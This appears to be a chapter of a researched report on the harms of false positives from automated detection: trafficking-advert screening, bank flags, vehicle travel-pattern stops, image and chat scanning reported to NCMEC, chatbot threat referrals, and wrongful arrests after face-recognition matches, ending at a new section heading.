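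The detailed instructions were an indicator list written in sentences. An advert was to be marked as risky if at least two of four conditions held: no identifiable employer and only phone or message contact, unclear pay, vague duties, and problematic screening or unrealistic claims. One advert that a model marked as risky promised $500 to $900 a day from an online marketing programme in return for "a small investment in yourself". The model's output reasonably described the offer as too good to be true and noted that victims might have to pay fees, but it then linked these features to trafficking and forced labour. The advert seems much more likely to be for an ordinary get-rich-quick scheme.

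More capable models will presumably be better at understanding slang, translating adverts and recognising when two adverts have the same author. They could also help investigators pull together other evidence. But even a perfect reading of an advert would not show whether the woman in it keeps her earnings or can leave. Testing a better model would also be no more meaningful as long as its answers are checked against opinions or phone numbers.

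Better labels have to come from investigations, which are slow. The National Institute of Justice study ran for three years on an award of $597,532, or roughly $1,900 for each of its 318 cases, though the money also paid for interviews, focus groups and analysis. By the end, the researchers knew the outcomes for 88% of their adverts, all connected with cases that police had already chosen to pursue.

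## What happens to people wrongly flagged for trafficking

Banks, websites and police act on flags long before anyone knows how a case will turn out. If the flag is wrong, they mistake an innocent person for a trafficker, or someone who sells sex by choice for a victim. The same records can lead to both mistakes, as when a bank sees that a couple share bills and concludes that they are a trafficker and his victim.

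People wrongly flagged as traffickers face arrest, frozen accounts and disgrace. When a woman is wrongly flagged as a victim, the people acting on the flag may make a welfare visit or remove her advert, which they regard as help. This help can lead to punishment. Selling sex is a crime in nearly all of the United States, so an officer there who decides that she isn't a victim may arrest her instead. Anyone who thinks unwanted help is harmless will see little harm in a false positive and, by the threshold rule given earlier, will act on the slightest suspicion.

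### What experts expect to go wrong

In *A Responsible Research and Innovation Approach to Assessing the Implications of Anti-Trafficking* (August 2025), Moyo, Albayaydh and colleagues asked people who work with trafficking detectors about the consequences of using them. The researchers, from the universities of Oxford and Nottingham, approached 28 people and interviewed 13: four computer scientists, three founders of anti-trafficking projects or experts in the field, two experts employed by anti-trafficking organisations, two retired police officers, a detective constable and a criminologist. The interviews averaged 45 minutes and covered tools used in Britain and the United States. The researchers did not interview survivors, for fear of retraumatising them, and none of the listed participants is described as a sex worker.

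The results are therefore experts' accounts of what can happen. The study did not measure how often these things happen, and it does not name anyone they happened to.

A police officer said that the stigma for people wrongly taken for traffickers could be "incredibly heavy". Participants also described families breaking down under suspicion and running short of money during legal proceedings. They thought most of those affected were men, so the women and children who depend on them could also be hurt. The paper adds that stigma can lead to bullying, violence and lost opportunities, and so to lost income, but this claim comes from earlier research about stigma in general. Participants did not blame the software for every such mistake, since users sometimes misread its results.

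Participants worried that police would use sex workers' own adverts to find and arrest them. One said of being treated as a trafficking victim, "I don't think all sex workers want to be treated that way." Several expected people of colour to suffer more, particularly in the United States, because of racial profiling and because face recognition is less accurate for them. Advert screening can add to this problem. The Fuller Project mentions a 2016 model that learned to treat the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking. A British officer replied that police do not intentionally target people who are not victims. That is no doubt true, but it does not resolve the concern, because false positives are unintentional.

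People who build and use these tools have little reason to exaggerate the damage, so their worries are more credible. But they may see only a small part of it, because people who are wrongly flagged seldom tell the developers. A thesis by Brown at Simon Fraser University in Canada gets closer to the people affected through 21 interviews with sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' rights groups. The interviewees feared that AI-based policing would do most harm to racialised, migrant and transgender sex workers, though they too were mostly worried about systems that developers were still proposing.

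### Banks

At Santander in Britain, software flagged a 34-year-old man who made regular payments to budget airlines, mobile phone companies and the advertising sites Vivastreet and Gumtree. The bank's reviewers investigated and reported the case to the National Crime Agency, and it led to a trafficking network, according to The Fuller Project. No single payment looked suspicious, and an independent sex worker might make all of them.

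If an analyst still finds the activity suspicious after this check, they pass it on, and the bank files a confidential report with the authorities. The bank does not need proof, because the law requires it to report suspicions. It may also close the account, which is a separate and often commercial decision.

The customer may learn nothing about the report. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, and British law makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal a report if that is likely to damage an investigation. These rules make sense because a trafficker who was warned could empty the account, destroy records or move the victims. But they also apply to innocent customers, and a bank that also closes the account has good reason to keep its explanation vague.

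This makes it very hard to prove that a wrong flag caused a particular closure. Olivia Snow, a dominatrix and a research fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, told The Fuller Project that she cannot send money from her bank account. She suspects her work is the reason but does not expect ever to know for sure. It is also a guess that a trafficking detector was involved.

Surveys show that sex workers often lose accounts. In a 2023 survey of people in adult entertainment by the Free Speech Coalition, an American trade group, 63% had lost a bank account or payment provider, 50% had been refused a loan and 39% had lost access to a credit-card network, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2024). Columbia News Service's *Sex Workers Say They Face Hurdles to Banking Access* (2023) cites a survey by the advocacy group SWOP Sacramento in which 45% had lost bank accounts.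 This is probably the survey behind the Center for LGBTQ Economic Advancement & Research's *Shut Down & Shut Out* (2021), which asked sex workers online about their bad experiences with banks, lenders and payment services. People with such experiences were presumably more willing to answer, so the true share among all sex workers may be lower.

Many of these closures result from bank policy and are not false positives. According to Columbia News Service, many large banks, including Bank of America, refuse any account connected with sex because they fear money-laundering fines, lawsuits and damage to their reputation. A bank that closes an escort's account under such a policy has identified the escort correctly, and software that was better at recognising sex work would lead it to close more accounts. The survey figures do not separate these closures from those that follow a trafficking flag,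 and the banks, which could separate them, do not publish the numbers.

Losing a bank account can make a person more likely to be flagged again. *Payment Rejected* (Herrmann and Redman, 2022) found that British banks had closed or frozen some sex workers' accounts, even personal ones, and that many sex workers now lie to banks about their work. An analyst who believes a customer is a freelance designer will find late-night cash deposits harder to explain. Some sex workers use no traceable payments at all. Human Rights Watch's *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* describes this as an ordinary safety tactic that is wrongly listed as a warning sign in anti-trafficking guidance.

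Other sex workers ask someone they know to hold their money. Meir argues in *Sex workers are the forgotten victims of debanking* that this exposes them to financial abuse and raises the risk of trafficking. Britain's bank regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has also warned of "significant harm" to sex workers who cannot get basic banking. The person holding the money risks being flagged too, because receiving several women's earnings looks very much like trafficking to a bank.

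### Websites

A website that flags an advert can delete it or ban the person who posted it. A 2018 US law known as FOSTA-SESTA gave companies a strong reason to do so. Until then, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. The new law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, whether or not anyone is coerced. It also opened websites to certain state prosecutions and private lawsuits over sex trafficking that Section 230 had blocked.

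The crime requires intent, so a company is not guilty just because it misses a trafficking advert. But it cannot be sure how a prosecutor or jury would interpret its decisions, and a trial is expensive even if the company wins. If it removes a harmless advert, the person who posted it can rarely get any compensation.

Under the threshold rule, a website's cheapest option can be to ban all escort adverts, even if few of them involve trafficking. Suppose that deleting a harmless advert costs the website $5 in lost fees, and that leaving up a trafficking advert costs it an average of $5,000 in legal risk. With these invented figures, the website saves money by deleting any advert with more than a 0.1% probability of trafficking. If 5.5% of escort adverts involve trafficking, as in the old estimate cited earlier, the average escort advert is 55 times over that threshold. The detector in the first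 worked example has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but an advert it did not flag would still have about a 0.6% probability of trafficking, which is also over the threshold. The website's calculation leaves out the income that advertisers lose.

How much harm the law did is harder to establish. Moyo and colleagues cite research that found websites have banned several sex workers since 2018, but they don't name anyone. Blunt and Wolf conducted a survey for the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling of 98 sex workers who work online and 38 who work mainly on the street. They concluded that those online had lost income and contact with one another, and that their safety and health had suffered.

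The samples are small, and the survey does not separate the effects of the law from those of losing Backpage, which the authorities seized shortly before the law took effect. Closing such a large site would have caused some of the losses even if no other company had changed its rules. Moyo and colleagues also cite evidence that closing popular sites pushed people into street work and under the control of third parties, which would mean that an attempt to remove traffickers from the internet gave some of them new victims.

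### Police visits to supposed victims

Police and charities use advert screening to decide whom to contact. *Modern Slavery* (2025), a page by the British advocacy group CARE, reports that two British charities, four police forces in several countries and the Danish Centre Against Human Trafficking use STIM, the list of 35 indicators described above. It also reports concern that the tool may expose sex workers to unwarranted police attention or arrest.

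A welfare check can harm sex workers even where selling sex is legal. In England, a flat where two women sell sex can count as a brothel, and running a brothel is a crime. Friends who share a flat for safety may therefore face more risk from a check than a woman working alone. A migrant without the right to work risks detention and deportation, whether or not anyone has coerced her.

A correct flag can also expose a real victim to some of the same dangers if the people acting on it are careless. Participants in the Oxford and Nottingham study said that traffickers often force people to break the law, for instance by committing visa fraud. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 protects some victims from prosecution for such crimes, but participants said that the United States had no similar law. Another participant warned that if a trafficker saw a helpline advert on a victim's phone, he might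 beat or kill her.

Police round up women in the name of fighting trafficking. A photograph published by The Fuller Project shows foreign women whom police took from karaoke bars to the city hall in Narathiwat, southern Thailand, in November 2018, during a campaign against prostitution and trafficking. Nothing suggests that software chose those bars. Neither Moyo and colleagues nor Human Rights Watch names a woman whom police detained or deported because a program had flagged her advert. What police do after other kinds of tip makes the danger real, but the harm from AI flags remains an inference. One reason for the lack of named cases may be that a woman cannot tell whether a program or a neighbour led the police to her.

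There is better evidence of surveillance. The Fuller Project summarises reporting by Forbes on Spotlight, a tool from the American charity Thorn that collects sex adverts for police to search. Forbes found that Spotlight had gathered the adverts of independent sex workers, often without their knowledge. It also found that police used such databases to watch women from a distance and did not step in when they were in danger, though protecting them was supposed to justify the surveillance.

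### Drivers whose journeys look suspicious

The most fully documented cases involve car journeys. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) investigates a programme that the US Border Patrol began about a decade ago to combat illegal border activity, including the trafficking of drugs and people. Cameras record number plates across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Short trips to the border region, back roads and rental cars can all count as suspicious. Agents inspect the flags and may pass a tip to local police, who look for a traffic offence that allows them to stop the car, in what officers call a "whisper stop".

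| Driver | What drew attention | Reason given for the stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, 2022 | A quick trip to South Texas | Drifting out of his lane | 76 minutes' detention and a search that found nothing |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, 2025 | A delivery run from South Carolina towards the Mexican border | Driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | Arrest over the cash he was carrying, but no charges |
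| Grace Knowles, 2025 | A road trip through several states | Staying too long in the left lane | Questions at the roadside |

Schott sells oilfield equipment and had been on a business trip. STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026) reports that intelligence staff called the trip a "one-day turnaround", a pattern officers sometimes associate with drug or human trafficking, and noted that he had dropped a woman off at a hotel. She was a business contact. Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* reports that a sheriff's deputy, Joel Babb, received the tip through a WhatsApp group from a man he knew only as "Kiki". A drug dog then signalled at the truck, which was another false positive. Plate cameras supplied the data, but STL.News reports that staff noticed the trip, so it is unclear how much an algorithm contributed.

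Gutierrez Lugo was driving for a small firm that delivers parcels to families in Mexico. The Border Patrol had told local police that his truck might contain contraband. The police found none, but an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors eventually gave up trying to keep the money, the truck and the trailer. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers. Experts in the interview study could only predict financial harm like this, which actually happened here, though the tip concerned contraband, not human trafficking.

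Knowles told her story to the American Civil Liberties Union, which published it in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026). By her account, the officer mentioned her "suspicious travel patterns" and talked about investigating human or drug trafficking. His system showed no sightings of her car in New Orleans because of a gap in the camera network, so he thought she was lying about having been there until she showed him a leaflet from a whiskey museum. The account is hers alone, and nobody has identified the system he used.

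No one knows how often such flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his team found contraband in 85% of cases once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These are recollections and an offhand comment, and they may describe different kinds of stop. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Schott, says the county used the practice on thousands of drivers over four years. If Babb's remark was roughly accurate, most of those drivers carried nothing illegal.

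### Why the harm is hard to undo

People can't challenge a flag they don't know about, and whisper stops are meant to keep them from finding out. Babb testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip without revealing its source. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid giving details of its cameras in court. Dropping charges helps the defendant, but it also means that no judge examines the flag.

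Schott had two unusual advantages: a dashboard camera that showed he had stayed in his lane, and lawyers who recovered WhatsApp messages that Babb had deleted. When he complained, the sheriff's office found no violation, so he sued. In September 2026, four and a half years after the stop, a federal jury found the stop unconstitutional and awarded him $76, a dollar a minute (Kirkpatrick, 2026, *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff*). The jury held the county liable for its policy on stops. The cameras behind the tip are federal, and the verdict against the county does not correct any records that federal agencies still hold about him.

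A wrong record is even harder to correct once other agencies have copies. The Border Patrol gets plate data from the Drug Enforcement Administration, private companies and local police, and for a time it could use at least 1,600 cameras run by the company Flock in 22 states. Agents and deputies also sent each other the home addresses and social media profiles of American citizens they had stopped. A driver who persuaded one agency to delete an entry would not know who else had it. Something similar may happen in banking. Policy Options reports that banks have cancelled the accounts of people who left the sex industry long ago.

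A bank customer can complain about a closed account but cannot contest a report that the bank is not allowed to disclose. After the private bank Coutts closed the British politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023, he obtained and published its internal dossier, which treated him as a risk to its reputation, and two senior executives resigned (University of Essex, 2023). Few customers have his public platform, and if the dossier had included a report of suspected trafficking, the bank would probably have had to withhold that part from him.

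Secrecy also hides the errors from the people who run the systems. A driver who believes he was stopped for a dangling air freshener will not report a false positive, and neither will a woman who thinks her bank dislikes her line of work. Schott guessed that for each person who sues, a thousand others go home frustrated and angry. The agencies do not publish how many people they flagged, stopped and let go, so nobody outside them can check his guess.

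## Users reported or banned after scans of images and chats

Companies that scan photographs and messages leave a better record of their errors than police who stop drivers do. When companies become aware of suspected child abuse images, online enticement or child sex trafficking on their services, US law requires them to report it to a single clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 99% of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

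### Matching known images and judging new ones

The older method looks for copies of images that people have already judged illegal. Software reduces each picture to a hash, a string of numbers used to identify it, and compares that with a list of hashes of known illegal images. Meta has used one such program, PhotoDNA, since 2011, according to its *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026). PhotoDNA also finds near-identical copies, because resizing a picture barely changes its hash. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies.

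New abuse images aren't on any list of known images, so to find them a company needs a classifier, a scoring model like those that screen adverts. The classifier scores pictures that nobody has judged before, and the features it detects, such as a small child and bare skin, also appear in bath-time and medical photographs.

Chats are even harder to judge than images, because whether a sexual message is a crime can depend on the ages of both people. The company may not know those ages, and a mistake about either one can make a lawful chat look like grooming. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reports that an internal Meta document from 2018 listed Instagram's lack of age data as one reason it struggled to enforce its rules. Meta now has an "adult classifier" to detect users who may be lying about their age, but it also produces false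 positives, and NCMEC complained that Meta had failed to deal with them.

Meta has also begun using a large language model to find adverts that look harmless but may lead people to illegal material on other sites. A reviewer can't check such a flag from the advert alone, so a person or an automated system has to follow the link. Meta says its systems now take the destination into account.

Matching files against known abuse images should produce far fewer mistakes than classifying them, but only if the match has to be close. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web for known abuse images before using them to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 files to NCMEC. People then reviewed these files and confirmed 4,376. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that 99.60% of the flags were therefore false positives. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’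 of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold". Before the review, an article from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, had treated the reported files as known images of real victims, which is what a hash match normally means.

If "billions" means at least two billion files, Amazon's false positive rate was at most 0.055%, or about one file in 1,800. But confirmed abuse images made up at most about two files in a million, so there were about 250 false positives for each confirmed image.

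No one lost an account because of these reports, since they did not identify any users. They made up about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received that year. Unlike with these reports, Amazon has people verify the matches in Amazon Photos, where a mistake would affect a customer. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

### Where a person looks

| Step | Does a person look at the file? |
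|---|---|
| The company's software scans it | No |
| The company reports it to NCMEC | Sometimes; Amazon's AI unit reported first and checked later |
| NCMEC sorts the report | Staff look at many new files, and software recognises those they have already labelled |
| Police receive the report | Often, but American police may need a warrant first |

Police need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has viewed it, and getting one can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*. A company that saves money by skipping its own review therefore delays the police. A later section covers the court rulings behind the warrant requirement.

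Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025, and its staff labelled 14.6 million of them. About half the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos were repeats, so software can reuse the existing labels, which also spares staff from viewing the same abuse again.

But a file's label doesn't show how the file got into someone's account. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's exploited children division, testified in New Mexico that Meta had sent reports about hacked accounts that named only the original owners. The images in such a report may well be illegal and correctly matched, but police still end up investigating the wrong person.

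### The fathers whose photographs Google flagged

In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a father in San Francisco after he photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. A similar case began the next day in Houston, where a paediatrician had asked a father for photographs of an infection. Kashmir Hill reported both cases in The New York Times in 2022, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and identified the men only as Mark and Cassio. Cassio, the Houston father, was buying a house at the time and lost the email account he was using to sign the documents.

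Google told Hill that its human reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. They had also found a video, six months older, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. EFF, an American digital rights group, says that Google employees looked through all of Mark's family photographs. The human review did not correct the software's mistake and added a second accusation. Mark appealed, and a few days later Google refused to restore the account.

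San Francisco police meanwhile obtained warrants for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches, location history, messages, photographs and videos, according to Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that the investigation lasted nearly ten months and concluded that "no crime occurred". The investigator had tried to reach Mark, but his email address and phone number, both with Google, no longer worked.

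Houston police also cleared Cassio. Mark sent Google the police finding, but the company still would not restore his account, which held more than a decade of emails and contacts and pictures of his son's first years. The police had seen what Google's reviewers saw and more, and reached the opposite conclusion, but Google did not have to follow it.

Google filed over 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Two errors are too few to establish an error rate, but they began a day apart, and Hill found the second by chance in an online post while reporting on the first. That would be surprising if such cases were very rare.

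### Account bans at Meta in 2025

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its report *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A local television report in the AI Incident Database describes one woman who lost her account, a paediatric intensive-care nurse in California whose work includes speaking up for children who have been assaulted.

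TechRound reports that Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. According to a BBC story republished by RTC89FM, a man called Salim got his Instagram and Facebook accounts back almost a week after the ban. Another man, Faisal, also got his back but worried that the ban would show up in a background check.

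Some of the people who complained presumably did break the rules, and 500 is a small number for a company with billions of users. The restored accounts are better evidence, because if Meta reverses a ban when a journalist calls, its ordinary appeals process has probably missed a mistake that a second look could have caught. Meta says people oversee its AI, but users told the BBC that reaching one of them often required a paid subscription, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*.

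A person can also lose several accounts over one mistake. Meta removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or for asking minors for sexual images, and then another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to those, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the original flags were wrong. A banned user may also not know whether Meta has reported them to NCMEC.

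### How many reports concern no crime

Germany publishes one of the few official figures. Its federal criminal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not (BKA, 2025). The force's president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse* that it passed cases on to state authorities only about 16,000 times.

Reports classed as "not criminal under German law" include much more than false positives, so they don't show that the scanners are wrong half the time. NCMEC has a category for "exploitative" pictures, which show a known victim but may not be illegal, such as a non-pornographic photograph associated with a set of abuse images. A scanner that flags one may have found what its operator wanted it to find. Other reports may concern something that is illegal in America but not in Germany, or contain too little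 information to tell whether a crime took place.

The 48% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the error rate for files than an estimate of it. The error rate for people could be higher, because a report about a hacked account can count as criminally relevant even though someone other than the person named committed the crime.

Switzerland's figures are more limited. A public hotline there received 4,472 reports of web addresses in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. Kinderschutz Schweiz's *Jahresbericht 2025* attributes the 2024 figure largely to a temporary wave of automated reports, and the Swiss federal police found nothing criminal in the material those reports flagged. This was a single wave at one hotline, so it is weak evidence about scanning by large platforms.

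German officials want to keep receiving the reports, regardless of how many prove useless. An interim European rule that allowed companies to scan voluntarily ended in 2026, and the federal police have called for a quick replacement, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. The force's president says three-quarters of the leads currently allow police to identify a suspect.

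### Tips that investigators cannot use

In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies that had sent it over 17 million reports the year before (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026). TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, including pictures of adults and of clothed children (The Washington Times, 2026). Discord reported adult and gore content.

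Other reports may have been correct but contained too little information to act on. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged over 80% of those unusable. They closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's for lack of the information needed to open an investigation. Like the German percentage, these figures don't measure the share of false positives, since a report with no location can still describe a real child.

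The volume of reports also hides real cases. McNulty testified that Meta repeatedly reported the same viral memes, and that about two-thirds of the US police units specializing in internet crimes against children at one point declined Meta's tips. Any real victims in those tips had to wait or went unnoticed. Despite sending so many reports, Meta failed on 11 occasions to escalate a report of a suicidal child.

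Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the excess after New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). He has a point, because a wrong report harms the company far less than a missed one, as with the websites that delete harmless adverts. But the law doesn't explain the repeated memes, and McNulty pointed out that it lets companies choose which details to include in a report.

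A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Trafficking reports then rose by 323% in a year. NCMEC regards the higher number as a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers sell online. But it also found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's enticement and trafficking reports, so the increase is not a reliable count of victims.

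After Grassley's inquiry, the companies promised changes. Discord said its reviewers would report only attachments that might be abuse images, and Roblox adjusted its threshold to send fewer useless reports. NCMEC later wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC takes money from the industry, including from Amazon, but it had bluntly criticized the same companies a few months earlier.

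Several of the changes add more personal data to each report. Meta is adding a user's last known coordinates to Instagram reports, and xAI is adding names, email addresses and phone numbers. This will help police reach children in danger, but it also makes the remaining false positives more harmful, because a detailed report can send police to an innocent user's home when they would not have acted on a vague one.

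### When chatbot companies call the police

Chatbot companies also send reports to NCMEC. Its 2025 figures include over 30,000 reports of people who tried to make abuse images by uploading a file and typing instructions to an AI system. However, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used its own rule to decide when to tell the police about threats of violence.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the posts to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some wanted to, but management decided the posts did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

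Canadian police allege that the following February, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Banning her first account had not kept her off ChatGPT, because she had a second one.

This was the opposite of what happened to Mark. The software flagged the account, so this was not a software false negative, but human reviewers decided not to act. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and would refer the same account to police "if it were discovered today", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

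Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily taken away firearms, according to Israel National News. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to do more, or they might have just filed it with more serious information they already had.

One terrible case is not enough to set a threshold. A person who describes gun violence over several days may be planning a murder, writing a thriller, designing a game or struggling with thoughts they would never act on. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming but belonged to people who hurt nobody.

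Suppose a company with a strict rule refers 100 users a year to police, one of whom is planning an attack. With a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including four who are planning attacks. These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare that the real proportions could easily be worse. With the looser rule, the company finds three more attackers and refers 1,897 more innocent people to police, about 632 for each extra attacker.

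Many people would accept that exchange if a referral meant a short, polite visit that reliably stopped the attack, but neither is certain. Officers who expect a mass shooter may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and a user who hears of such visits may stop confiding in a chatbot that might have steered them towards help. The extra referrals also take up police time. Child protection units refused Meta's tips when too many were useless, and police who receive thousands of violent short stories from chatbot companies could do the same.

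## Arrests after a wrong face match or weapon alert

Mark and Cassio lost their accounts because Google wrongly flagged them, but police looked at the evidence and cleared both men. An innocent person is worse off when the police trust a wrong flag, because they may have to prove their innocence while in jail. In most documented cases of this kind, the flag came from a face search.

### How a face search produces a suspect

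A face search starts with a picture of someone police want to identify, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with a database of photographs, such as mugshots and driving-licence pictures, and ranks the most similar ones by score. The list may contain dozens or hundreds of faces, and an analyst or detective picks one to investigate, or none.

Only one person on the list can be the offender, so all the others are false positives. If the database has no photograph of the offender, everyone on the list is a false positive.

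Western Australia's vans compared passers-by with a few thousand people whom police already wanted. A face search covers far more people, most of whom police have no reason to suspect. Florida's system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could use it. These figures come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested.

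A bigger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also contains closer lookalikes. If one innocent face in a million looked enough like the offender to fool an analyst, a list of 4,000 people would contain such a lookalike in about one search in 250, while a database of 38.5 million images would contain about 38 in every search. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the real rate would depend on the quality of the picture.

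### Why a witness can repeat the software's mistake

Detectives often test a match by showing a witness a photograph of the candidate alongside photographs of five "fillers", people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who look like the candidate so that he does not stand out.

A lineup works reasonably well when police found the suspect through something other than his face, such as a tip or a number plate. If the tip was wrong, he probably looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. A witness who guesses will then pick him about one time in six, so a pick is some evidence of guilt.

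After a face search, the candidate is in the line-up because his face is among the closest to the offender's in the whole database. The fillers resemble the offender only because they look like the candidate. Even an innocent candidate is therefore probably the person in the line-up who looks most like the offender, and a witness who remembers the offender well may pick him for that reason.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. It starts from a 20% probability that the candidate is guilty.

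| | Suspect found through a tip | Suspect found through a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 6 | 1.2 |
| Probability of guilt after one witness picks him | 60% | 23% |
| Probability of guilt after two witnesses pick him | 90% | 26% |

Even 26% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two witnesses' errors as unrelated, and the same resemblance could fool both. The ACLU's lawyers may go too far in arguing that a witness in this position only repeats the match. If witnesses picked the innocent lookalike just 20% of the time, the ratio would be 3, and one pick would raise the probability of guilt to 43%. But detectives don't know how closely the lookalike resembles the culprit, so they can't tell how much a pick should raise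 that probability.

According to the ACLU, witnesses chose the wrong person from a line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. Cases where a witness rejected the face-match candidate probably never led to an arrest, so this figure doesn't show how often line-ups mislead.

### Robert Dillon

Dillon was a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Six people or offices then had a chance to notice that Dillon was the wrong man. The table is based on his lawyers' complaint, which gives one side's version.

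| Who checked | What happened | What they could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant James Walters, who ran the face search | He reported a "93% match" with Dillon | The picture was probably a phone photograph of a computer screen, with the face turned and partly in shadow |
| Officer Scott O'Connell, who telephoned Dillon | Dillon denied it and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Whether the man in the footage had a scar |
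| The restaurant manager, who saw the line-up | She was certain that Dillon was the man | She had called the man a regular customer, which hardly fits someone who lives 300 miles away |
| An analyst who searched number-plate records | She found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | A reason to doubt the match, though he could have used another car |
| Prosecutors and a judge | The judge signed a warrant | Not much, because O'Connell left out the denial, the scar, the plate search and the distance |
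| The deputy who arrested Dillon | He said it was "all Jacksonville" | The scar, though he had no part in the investigation |

O'Connell had other ways to test the match. The girl had spoken to the man, but no one showed her any photographs. The restaurant might have had clearer footage from the man's earlier visits, and he had apparently ordered through an app, which would have left payment or contact details. Dillon's lawyers say O'Connell did not ask for the footage or the app records. He wrote in his warrant application that the manager had picked the same man as the software, as if police had two separate reasons to suspect him.

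Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month during the best part of the stone crab season, and he fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, but his mugshot stayed online, and strangers still ask him about the case. He now avoids joking with children in shops.

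None of the agencies has apologised. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision on a warrant was up to prosecutors alone. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff whose office ran the search, said a face match alone was not probable cause, the standard of evidence American police need for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on it.

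Dillon originally sued all three agencies, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The July 2026 amended complaint drops Pinellas County and adds claims against O'Connell and Walters personally.

### Jalil Richardson

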